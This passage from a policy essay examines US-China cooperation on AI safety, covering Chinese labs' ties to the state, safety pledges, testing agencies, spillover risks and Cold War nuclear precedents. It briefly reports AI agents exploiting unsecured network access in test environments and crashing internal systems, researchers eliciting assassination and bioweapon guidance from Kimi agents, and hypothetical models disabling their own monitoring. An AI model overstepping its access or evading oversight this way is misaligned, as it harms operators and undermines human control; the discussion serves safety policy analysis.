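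**DeepSeek.** Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 as an offshoot of his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He still holds 67.4 per cent of the company after a funding round of roughly 100 billion yuan, down from 81.65 per cent in June, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator* lists the new shareholders as including Tencent, the chipmaker SMIC, and the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom. BGR's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* puts the state-owned part of the round at 27 per cent. At the reported valuation of about 608 billion yuan, that is roughly 4 per cent of the company, too little to outvote Liang.

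Liang also has some independence in computing. High-Flyer stockpiled Nvidia chips before the 2022 American export controls, and DeepSeek has reportedly begun designing its own chip to rely less on Nvidia and Huawei (Human Rights in China, *Digital Rights Report July 2026*, 2026). Whether to add a test or delay a release is therefore probably Liang's decision. In May he repeatedly told investors that he was committed to artificial general intelligence (Jiang, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, 2026), so he would probably be more receptive to a proposal for better testing than to one for a pause.

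Liang also needs officials' cooperation for other things. In October DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, completed a state registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). DeepSeek may also list its shares in 2027. A Chinese listing would need the securities regulator's clearance, so until then Liang has an unusually good reason to avoid displeasing the government.

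**Zhipu**, also known as Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and has taken money from several local-government funds. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in August, before publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, Zhipu reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. This suggests that management can put safety work ahead of a release. Its control over disclosing vulnerabilities appears more limited. Zhipu had built a public ledger of vulnerabilities the model had identified, which it said listed only those already public. It then removed the ledger from its website and posted a notice there that future findings will go through state databases. Colville concludes that the government can decide whether such disclosures happen.

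Because Zhipu is listed in Hong Kong, it must publish price-sensitive information promptly. A serious accident could therefore oblige it to tell shareholders something that officials in Beijing would prefer to keep quiet. No such case has yet tested whether the disclosure rule would prevail over the officials' wishes.

**Shanghai AI Laboratory** is the closest of the three to the state, and it has also published the most detailed account of how a developer should manage frontier risks, so closeness to the state evidently doesn't imply indifference to safety. Its director, Zhou Bowen, can presumably approve a new test or a joint paper with less commercial worry than Liang, since the laboratory has no investors expecting a return. However, he cannot bind DeepSeek or Alibaba. An agreement with his laboratory would mostly affect how Chinese scientists evaluate models, and would reach the most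 widely used products only if a regulator or a company adopted the method.

A Chinese analyst who asked the same questions about Anthropic would find many reasons to worry. Since April 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret environment. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of the company's models. Asia Society observes that such co-operation can reinforce Beijing's belief that American labs are becoming part of the national-security state.

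Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that the company is not an obedient arm of the state. Anthropic's executives can approve a new safety test themselves, but they would need to satisfy the Commerce Department before showing a restricted model to a Chinese scientist. They are in much the same position as Liang in that respect.

Chinese companies argue with their government, sometimes successfully. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration drafted rules requiring training data and output to be true and accurate, a standard no developer could meet. Scholars objected in public, and Baidu and other companies lobbied in private. According to the Carnegie Endowment history, the milder version issued that July included many of the experts' suggestions. People who treat a lab as a mere arm of its state overlook such disagreements. They go to the foreign ministry and expect the lab to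 obey, and they dismiss whatever the lab does on safety as propaganda.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lab as free of the state because a private person owns it. A foreigner who makes this mistake may get a founder to sign a promise that the founder has no power to keep, or may ask an engineer for information that the engineer could go to prison for sharing. Zhipu's ledger is a mild example of why this assumption is risky.

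### What Chinese labs have done on safety

In a pledge, a company states what it intends to do. In a published procedure, it commits to particular tests and to particular actions if the results are bad. Evidence of practice is something outsiders can examine, such as a test result or a change to a model. Chinese developers have made many pledges but have so far published few detailed procedures. Evidence of practice began to appear in 2026.

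Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Signatories promised to publish a framework explaining how they assess risks and when they would decline to deploy a model. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by mid-2025, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

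In December 2024 DeepSeek and sixteen other companies signed the Chinese industry's own Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) took this as a sign that leading developers in both countries quietly agree that safeguards are necessary. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. Defenders of the companies reply that the second round was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had by then reported on how they were carrying out the first. If so, DeepSeek's absence means little, though a company's report on its own compliance is weak evidence that it kept its commitments.

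The most substantial published procedure is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released in July 2025 along with results from their own frontier-risk evaluations. The commercial developers have offered less. According to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, DeepSeek says it runs red-team tests throughout development, and it recommends restricting AI agents' permissions and requiring human approval for significant operations. This advice is sensible for users but does not commit DeepSeek to withholding a model that fails a test.

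The best evidence of what labs do in practice comes from the autumn of 2026 and concerns hacking. Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's own benchmark, against 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. By the same figures, the filtered model still beat its predecessor, so Moonshot slowed the growth of a dangerous ability without reversing it. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent also reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. Alibaba's step is the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether the weights have been published.

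State-backed testers also have evidence, but much of it is hard to use. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It put one in its safest class, three at low risk, nine at medium and two at high. But CAICT anonymises most of its reported results, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes, so outsiders often can't tell which developer has a problem. In February 2026 CAICT released a new version of its benchmark with much more emphasis on frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

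The labs disclose small failures in their own papers more openly than one might expect. Colville found accounts of agents that exploited network access their test environments had left open, and in some cases crashed internal systems. He found no accounts of an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outsider. But many of the companies withhold details of internal safety tests, so the lack of such accounts is weak evidence that this hasn't happened.

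The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral. The index relies heavily on what companies disclose, so a careful but secretive lab would also do badly. Still, two of the three failing companies were Western, which is a reason not to treat poor safety as a specifically Chinese problem.

### The agencies that know and the agencies that decide

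Even a lab that wants to cooperate may need an official's permission, and the officials who understand the request are rarely those who can grant it. Asia Society calls this the expertise-authority gap. Its account of the agencies, brought up to date with the October export rules, can be set out by function:

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear risks | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutes |
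| Clearing a model for public release | No agency; developers submit models voluntarily | Cyberspace Administration |
| Controlling transfers abroad | Commerce Department | Ministry of Commerce, though the state planning commission can step in |
| Judging threats to the state | National Security Agency and other intelligence agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the military |
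| Talking to the other government | Treasury, with a natural role for the State Department | Foreign Ministry; Vice-Premier He Lifeng on trade |

CAISI, a centre within the Commerce Department, has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the American government, but it can only make recommendations. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but an intelligence service is an awkward choice to start a conversation with China.

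On the Chinese side, Western officials often look for a counterpart to CAISI and find the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of institutions set up by some of the country's leading AI thinkers. Several of its members test models, but the association itself does not. The Foreign Ministry can negotiate principles but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the agencies that manage AI. The Cyberspace Administration is better placed because it answers to a Party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a position, so its warnings about AI are likely to reach the top leadership quickly.

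The gap has ordinary causes. People learn to test frontier models by working closely with the labs that build them, and only a few small bodies do this. Agencies with other jobs, such as censorship, trade and espionage, have accumulated power over companies for decades. In China, Xi has also divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders. In the United States, experience at a leading lab can count against an expert, as Burns discovered.

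China's draft export rules offer a small piece of evidence that the gap is real. One of their criteria for a controlled model is a place in the world's top ten, which the ministry would judge from public rankings by unnamed "mainstream" testing organisations. The ministry would probably not need those rankings if it had a trusted evaluator of its own.

Asia Society probably overstates the case when it blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on the generalists who staffed it. The two delegations had different aims, and better engineers would not have changed that. But the gap helps explain why the Lima statement on nuclear weapons was possible while nothing similar exists for frontier models. Two presidents can agree to keep humans in charge of a nuclear launch without testing anything, but to agree on which models are dangerous, they would need testers both governments trust.

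The composition of a delegation is therefore worth watching. When Britain and China held their first official AI dialogue in May 2025, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department led for China, whereas the North America department had led in Geneva, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Asia Society suggests looking for Zeng Yi, who runs a Beijing institute for AI safety, in the next team that meets the Americans. He knows how to evaluate a model, but the team would still need an official with the power to act on the result.

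### Moving a lab that refuses contact

Some labs will not reply. Outsiders can still try to influence them, but the evidence that they can succeed is uneven.

**Customers.** A bank that pays for a model can ask for test results before it signs. Chinese developers have a commercial reason to enter CAICT's tests, since a good score helps them sell. But there is no known case of a customer persuading a Chinese lab to adopt a measure against loss of control or terrorist misuse. Developers abroad have been turning to Chinese models because they are cheap, and users who download the weights for free can't pressure a lab by withholding payment.

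**Foreign markets.** Zhipu sells its models through Amazon Web Services, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). An American cloud company could refuse to sell a lab's models unless the lab publishes a safety procedure, though there is no public sign that any has. Washington has used threats for other purposes. In July, Bessent put sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named companies, "on the table" after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying American models, according to Lawfare. Zhipu's experience suggests that a ban may not achieve much. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, but by July 2026 RANE rated its GLM 5.2 almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws.

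The evidence is strongest for **domestic regulators**. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba and then ByteDance took AI agent features offline because of new rules on humanlike AI services, as Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported. It is less clear that the proposed export ban led to the autumn's cuts to hacking ability. The cuts came after the proposal, but Moonshot announced its filtered model only about a week after the draft appeared, and it must have started removing training data well before that. Zhipu's review was in August.

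Private pressure may have come first. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Ministry of Commerce was already consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on export limits in July. Or the companies may have had their own worries, as Yao's remark suggests. In either case, a foreigner can only try to persuade a Chinese regulator that the danger is real, and a regulator that is persuaded may respond by making the lab more secretive.

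**Scientific standing.** Researchers want other researchers' respect, and this seems to influence institutes. Zhou Bowen sits with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell on the steering committee of the *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety research whose lead writers were Casper and Mindermann (2026). His laboratory's risk framework also builds on international practice. The committee's Chinese members come from universities, institutes and Concordia AI, and none represents a commercial developer. There is no good evidence that foreign scientists' respect has changed what a company such as DeepSeek releases.

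Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can test the model without the lab's permission. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 in July. A lab may also respond to what outsiders find. Mint reported that Moonshot opened a review after researchers got its Kimi agents to reveal how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. That is the clearest known case of outsiders getting a Chinese lab to act on a shared hazard, although opening a review doesn't mean the lab has fixed the problem.

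This lever may weaken. Alibaba has already withheld the weights of its latest flagship model, and the proposed export rules could require a licence to transfer the weights of the largest models. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against control. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* discusses one possibility, a system of tiers. If the strictest tier covered the strongest models, outsiders would lose access to the ones they most need to test.

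## Choosing safety measures that do not strengthen the rival

If American researchers show a Chinese developer how to keep its AI agents within their assigned tasks, the agents become less likely to break into a hospital's network, but also more useful to paying customers and the Chinese army. This second effect is capability spillover, a gain in a model's power as a side effect of sharing safety knowledge. Nobody can avoid it entirely, because a model that does what its owner wants is both safer and more useful, but some measures cause much less of it than others.

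It helps to follow a fixed order when choosing a measure. The first step is to name the hazard and list the measures that might reduce it. The next is to estimate how much safety each would add and what the rival could learn from it or exploit. The last is to pick the least revealing form that still works. Many proposals skip the first step and begin with a measure that somebody already likes.

### From a hazard to a measure

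Rivals can agree on a phrase and mean different things by it, so the name of a hazard should describe an event. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, notes that Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI could mean protecting users or protecting China's technology from foreigners. A description such as "an AI agent copies itself to a computer that its developer does not control" is harder to misread.

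Shortly before the September summit, Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had experience of talks with China, and six people active in unofficial AI dialogues, to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The former officials gave only two topics better than even odds of a productive dialogue: nuclear risk, and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. When Kimmel combined feasibility with value, chemical, biological and nuclear threats came near the top, along with risks from non-state actors. The evidence is thin, because he surveyed only thirteen people, found mostly through his own contacts, and their ratings can't show what Beijing would accept. The ratings still point to a problem for cooperation, since the hazards on which the two governments agree most easily are often the ones whose technical details are most dangerous to share.

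Candidate measures for the escaped agent might include a test of whether a model can copy itself, an alarm for unusual network traffic, and an agreed form for warning the other country. How much safety each adds depends on what the laboratory already does. A checklist for closing off network access would probably have stopped the Chinese agents that exploited gaps in their test environments, and their developers would have learned almost nothing from it about building stronger models. A laboratory that already closes off network access would gain nothing from the checklist.

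Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, identify several kinds of technical research that would do little to strengthen a rival. These include anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system behaves oddly, and multi-agent safety, which concerns accidents that arise when systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the American "flash crash" of 2010. Multi-agent safety seems especially suitable for rivals, because an American and a Chinese system could cause an accident together even if each were safe alone. Guest and Williams acknowledge that many other safety insights would help a rival at least somewhat.

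### Four risks of joint work

Bucknall and colleagues offer the fullest framework for judging what a rival might gain. They identify four risks.

Joint work may advance the global frontier, which is the most that any model can do. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both easier to steer and more useful. In a less obvious case that Guest and Williams describe, safety research into how models work internally seems to have helped others build models that can handle longer texts.

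Joint work may also help the rival more than the leader. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead. A shared technique that moves both countries forward by three months leaves the gap unchanged but gives both three months less to prepare for more dangerous models. If the leader already had the technique, only the rival moves forward, and the gap falls to nine months. A government that cares only about its lead will worry about the second case, while one that fears losing control of AI should worry about both.

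The work may also expose sensitive information beyond AI. To estimate what an AI-assisted attack could do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weaknesses, which no government wants to describe to an enemy. Finally, a rival may use cooperation to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

Bucknall and colleagues apply these risks to four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared software and computers for safety research, and evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. Their ratings are:

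| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes sensitive information | Gives opportunities for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

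Protocols are the best choice because they mostly write down what both sides already know. Their main danger is that governments sometimes use standards to favour their own companies. Verification is also a good choice because the parties can decide beforehand which facts to check. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution, so each knew roughly how much the other would see. An inspector in a data centre might still notice how its security works, and a rival might build a flaw into a jointly designed checking tool to fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

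Infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. A shared computing cluster that can run safety experiments can also train a model for a weapon designer. Some infrastructure is harmless, such as the testing software that Britain's AI Security Institute publishes. Evaluations are risky because a good tester tries to draw out the most a model can do, which is also what a developer wants. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

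These ratings are a group of experts' judgements rather than measurements, and each row averages over very different activities. A test for biased answers and a test for help with nerve agents both count as evaluations. More importantly, Bucknall and colleagues do not try to estimate the benefits, so their framework can rule out a measure as too risky but can't show that a low-risk one is worth the trouble. A protocol that records common knowledge, for example, reveals little but may not teach a laboratory much either.

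### The locks on nuclear weapons

People who favour sharing safety technology with rivals often cite permissive action links, the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. President Kennedy decided to buy them for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). American officials feared "an ally seizing a weapon" or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive.

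Accounts differ on what Washington then told Moscow. Bucknall and colleagues say it shared "basic designs", citing a 2024 article by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. The most easily traced disclosure is a public speech by John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, at a conference in Ann Arbor in December 1962. He described the locks and the reasons for having them, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would take similar precautions. There is no good public evidence that Washington handed over a working lock, the wiring that connected it to a warhead, or any codes, although some retellings say it gave the Soviets the technology itself. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the early locks were simple enough to describe without compromising weapons secrets, which is more consistent with explaining the principle than with transferring hardware. The Soviet Union later used locks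 of its own, but it had always guarded its warheads closely, so nobody can say how much the American disclosure contributed.

When Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen, Chinese specialists told him they wanted the locks. Agnew supported the request but could not persuade the American government, according to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. Hecker, who also directed Los Alamos, told Washington in 1994 that China's warheads appeared to lack some basic protections against accidental detonation. He thought Russia might already have helped China with the locks by then. If so, the American refusal did not keep the technology from China, and the United States lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

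One reason for the refusal was that later American locks sit deep inside the warhead, so a full explanation would reveal something about the warhead's design. Another was that safety was hard to separate from military strength in China's programme. When Hecker visited in October 1994, his hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. That same week, China conducted a test that, according to the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, demonstrated principles for more advanced warheads. A later test, in July 1996, did involve a safer explosive.

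The visitors learned things too. Agnew took home rock samples from the test site because American scientists wanted to know how the ground there carried the shock of an explosion. Hecker found that the 1994 visit gave the Americans far more insight into China's weapons establishment than they had ever had. An exchange on safety can therefore benefit the side that seems to be giving, so the other side has good reason to be suspicious.

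Laboratories can share the principle behind many AI safety measures while withholding sensitive details. For example, a laboratory can say that it tests whether a model tries to escape, and even describe how it judges the result, without publishing the prompts that brought out the worst behaviour.

### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which sharing plays a minor part. Each country would reduce the risks from its own models because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. The two governments would exchange some information on new threats and on ways to detect dangerous abilities, and each would try to understand how the other regulates AI. A binding agreement would be a bonus. Sheehan would also refuse to trade safety measures for looser controls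 on chips.

Sheehan's proposal doesn't require the Americans to trust Chinese officials who say they take a risk seriously. A few hours of technical questions will often show whether anyone in Beijing has thought hard about it. An official whose agency tests models for a dangerous ability should be able to explain what counts as a failure. Sheehan accepts that officials who understand a risk may still not act on it.

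Parallel action relies on each country's self-interest, which produces too little safety when much of the damage would cross the border, and better dialogue won't change that. Suppose a containment system costs a laboratory's country 8 units and prevents 12 units of expected harm, half of it abroad. The country saves itself only 6 units, so it has no selfish reason to buy the system, even though the two countries together would be better off by 4. If each agreed to buy the system on condition that the other did too, both would gain. Dangers that cross borders are also the kind that make rivals talk in the first place. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach may be insufficient.

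As an example, he says America would probably want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that would make a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable. This is a sensible rule of thumb for deciding what to share, but he does not explain how anyone would measure the percentages.

Suppose testers give a model 1,000 chances to switch off its own monitoring, and it does so 40 times. With the new technique it does so 30 times, which makes it 25 per cent safer on this test. Chance could easily produce that difference, which is about 1.2 times its standard error. To reach twice the standard error, a common threshold, testers would need about 2,700 trials of each version. The side effect that Sheehan wants negotiators to watch closely, a 2 per cent gain in capability, is harder to detect. If a model's score on a general test rises from 50 to 51 per cent, testers would need about 20,000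 questions for each version to reach the same threshold, though fewer if both versions answer the same questions.

Even a precise estimate of how much a safety technique improves performance may not apply abroad. A technique that improves a well-trained American model by 2 per cent might improve a Chinese one by 10 per cent if its developer has not yet solved the same problem. Where a Chinese laboratory has published a model's weights, American researchers can measure the gain before they share anything by testing that model with and without the technique. But a test of ordinary failures is weak evidence of whether a technique prevents disasters, because it could prevent a quarter of small mistakes and still fail to prevent a rare, catastrophic one.

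A safer model may also attract more users. If a technique cuts the chance of an accident by 25 per cent per use, and use rises by a third because customers now trust the model, the expected number of accidents stays the same (0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1). Any larger increase in use would raise it. Only the extra use that the technique causes should count, since most models would have spread anyway. The nuclear locks had a similar effect, because they made each weapon harder to misuse and so made it easier to station weapons across Europe. The National Security Archive records that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the dispersal of weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the locks.

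The risk of strengthening the rival is greatest with techniques that make a model more reliable. A general who distrusts an AI system because it ignores one order in fifty may field it once that falls to one in five thousand. A technique that only detects a failure and shuts the system down is better to share, because it limits the damage without making the system much more attractive to him.

### Three measures compared

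Suppose the two governments are considering sharing general methods for testing models, sharing questions that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons, or agreeing on a form for reporting AI incidents. Bucknall and colleagues do not rate these measures separately, but their reasoning extends to them as follows.

| | General testing methods | Biological test questions | Incident report form |
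|---|---|---|---|
| Safety gain | Large for a laboratory that tests little | Small if the rival has good biologists | Small until an accident happens |
| Advances the frontier | Little | Little | No |
| Advances the rival | Somewhat, if the methods draw out a model's best performance | Somewhat, by giving it a target | No |
| Exposes sensitive information | Little | A great deal | Little while the form is blank |
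| Gives opportunities for harm | Few | The rival can train on the questions and fake a result | Vague wording can excuse silence |
| Least revealing form | A written procedure without the prompts | A list of topics, with each side writing its own questions | Agreed definitions and headings |

The **biological questions** are the easiest to reject. A good set would help someone trying to make a weapon by showing which steps the sharer's experts consider difficult. Sharing also spoils the test, because a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to give harmless answers to them, which makes its score meaningless. China has plenty of biologists who can write their own questions, so the two sides would only need to agree on which topics a test should cover and how experts should check its quality. Researchers are also working on secure systems that run one party's questions on another's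 model without revealing the questions or the model, but the early versions are only proofs of concept.

**General testing methods** are more promising. Without sharing secret prompts, laboratories could compare how many attempts they give a model, whether they let it use tools, and how they keep test questions out of its training data. But a weak attempt to draw out a dangerous ability can make a dangerous model look safe. An American tester who withholds his best techniques protects the American lead but leaves his Chinese colleague with a less reliable test. It may be worth sharing more about tests for escape and self-copying, since a false assurance could harm both countries. Guest and Williams include technical details of tests for evading oversight among their lower-risk topics. For cyberattacks, it is unwise to share more than a written outline, because the same techniques would help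 the rival's hackers.

The **incident form** reveals the least, and the two governments could agree on it soonest. It does not make any model safer by itself, and a completed form may be much more sensitive than a blank one. But unless the two sides agree on what counts as an incident, either can later say it had nothing to report. A reasonable package would start with the form and add an outline of testing methods, and each country would write its own biological questions.

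### Signs of a leak

An exchange can leak secrets unnoticed, and people can also blame it for leaks that happened elsewhere. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear laboratories ran a joint programme on subjects such as protecting nuclear materials from theft. American agencies limited its scope and supervised it closely, and Hecker complains that his scientists lost their ties with China's weapons designers as a result. The programme still collapsed after a congressional committee concluded in 1999 that China had stolen American warhead designs. Much of the evidence came from an informant who approached the CIA in 1995. The programme's first workshops took place in 1996, so they can't have been the source, although Chinese scientists had been visiting American laboratories since the 1970s. Hecker ran one of the laboratories under suspicion, so he has an interest in defending the exchange,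 but the dates support him on this point.

Anyone who runs an AI exchange should test the rival's public models before the exchange starts and keep a record of what each side disclosed and when. If the rival's models later improve sharply on the tasks the two sides discussed, but much less on similar tasks they did not discuss, the exchange may be the cause. If the models improve about equally on both, ordinary progress is a better explanation. Another warning sign is a product announcement that presents a shared safety technique as a gain in speed or reliability.

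Earlier signs of bad faith usually appear in the conversation. Visitors may first ask how a laboratory decides that a model has failed, then move on to the exact prompts, the training data or the scores of unreleased models. Engineers who train models may replace the safety researchers at meetings. These changes don't prove bad faith, since curious scientists also ask for details, but the host can return to general principles and see whether the visitors still want to talk.

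One's own delegates can also leak information, sometimes without revealing a technical secret. Guest and Williams point out that a developer that mentions new tests for a particular danger may suggest that its unreleased model has begun to pose that danger. A sudden increase in precautions can suggest the same thing. Learning how far the developer has got may be enough to make the rival hurry. Delegates should agree beforehand which unreleased models they will not discuss, and should treat even a remark about why a colleague was too busy to come as a possible disclosure.

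## Making first contact through scientists and laboratories

A good proposal can fail if the wrong person takes it to the other side. In January 1986 Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, drafted identical letters to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. He asked each leader to let private scientists place seismometers, which record ground tremors, around his country's nuclear test site. He showed the drafts over lunch to Vitaly Churkin, a counsellor at the Soviet embassy in Washington. Churkin insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to join the Soviet moratorium on testing. In *Thomas B. Cochran Oral History* (2026), Cochran says this demand "basically scuttled the idea".

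Moscow was open to the proposal. Three months earlier, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had told the American physicist Frank von Hippel at a conference in Copenhagen that foreigners could set up seismometers around the main Soviet test site. *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) calls this an astonishing reversal of Soviet secrecy. Churkin's job was to promote the moratorium, so he saw the letters as a chance to do so. Scientists reached an agreement four months after the lunch.

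### Who should go first

Scientists are a good choice when a measure is technical and they can demonstrate it, but a poor one when the measure needs a minister's consent and none of them can reach a minister. Former officials usually can, and they know how to present a proposal so that a ministry can accept it, but few could explain how a laboratory tests whether a model can escape. The strongest teams have both. Cochran's group included Adrian DeWind, a New York lawyer who chaired the NRDC and knew the deputy secretary of state.

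A company can approach another directly about measures the recipient has the authority to order itself, such as closing off network access during tests. But the recipient may suspect a competitor of trying to learn its secrets, and lawyers on both sides will want to check export rules before anyone replies. A third country is useful when direct contact would embarrass one of the governments, or when neither will grant visas to the other's experts.

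### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

After the failed lunch, Cochran asked Jeremy Stone, the head of the Federation of American Scientists, how to talk to Soviet scientists. Stone invited him to a meeting in Virginia, where Cochran presented his idea to a Soviet delegation. Von Hippel then raised it with Velikhov in Moscow, and Velikhov agreed to hold a workshop there in May.

Before they left, Cochran and DeWind briefed the deputy secretary of state, John Whitehead. He sent them a short letter asking them to keep American policy in mind, but he neither endorsed nor opposed the trip. They took this as permission to go.

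Velikhov took a bigger risk by signing the agreement with DeWind on 28 May 1986, six days after Cochran had presented the proposal. According to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the agreement provided for three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country, to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban. In a 1987 talk, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran said that Velikhov had obtained approval for the basic idea before he signed. But in 2026 Cochran recalled that Velikhov had signed without all the permissions he needed and never got the rest.

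Events in July suggest that the first approval was informal at best. The American team arrived in Moscow with 20 tons of equipment and found that Velikhov was in hospital and that they had no permission to travel to the test site. Cochran overcame the objection with a memorandum, which he and Velikhov signed, accepting that the project did not need to record Soviet weapons tests. The team set up its first station, at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, on 9 July. The Soviet Communist Party Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986), dated the same day, approved the project and put Velikhov in charge, giving him the permission six weeks late.

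Cochran's concession hurt the project less than it might seem. Under a test ban, inspectors need to know that nobody has tested in secret, and scientists can use earthquakes, mining blasts and background noise to work out how small an explosion a station would detect. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, a military official flew to each station a few days before each test to shut down and seal the instruments. At first the stations were off about half the time because the team had trouble getting back to restart them. But the NRDC now received formal notice of tests that Moscow had never announced before.

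The American government was the more difficult host. It would let the Soviet seismologists stay for only seven days. It also would not let them see the proposed sites in Nevada unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of its preferred measuring technique. The Soviet government refused because accepting might have looked like endorsing the technique. The two teams instead met in California and chose the Nevada sites from slides, rock samples and maps.

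The scientific results bore on an American accusation that Moscow had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on tests. The rock under Kazakhstan weakens seismic waves less than the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet explosion registers as larger at a distant station than an American one of equal force. American officials had not fully corrected for this when they made the accusation. Early data from the stations were consistent with Soviet compliance, and Amramina and Pilipenko (2018) report in *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* that the project concluded the accusation was wrong.

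The project's political effect is harder to measure. In August 1986 Representative Edward Markey showed the first seismogram on the floor of the House. The House voted the same day for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet moratorium continued, but it dropped the measure that October, before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Congress did legislate an end to testing in 1992, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed. Amramina and Pilipenko credit the project with breaking a deadlock in the official negotiations. That is probably too generous, because Gorbachev had decided to allow foreign monitoring before the Americans arrived, though the project did make his decision visible and hard to dismiss.

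Amramina and Pilipenko date the end of the scientists' work to 1989, a year after the two governments themselves measured each other's explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment.

Critics at the time saw the seismic monitoring project as Soviet propaganda. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times that he strongly suspected Moscow of having reasons "other than just scientific" (*2 UCSD Scientists Will Check Soviet Nuclear Tests*). He was right, as the Party's resolution ordered its propaganda department to promote the project with an interview in Pravda and a television report from one of the stations. But the publicity did not change what the seismometers recorded. A partner's political motive does less damage when the exchange produces data that both sides can check.

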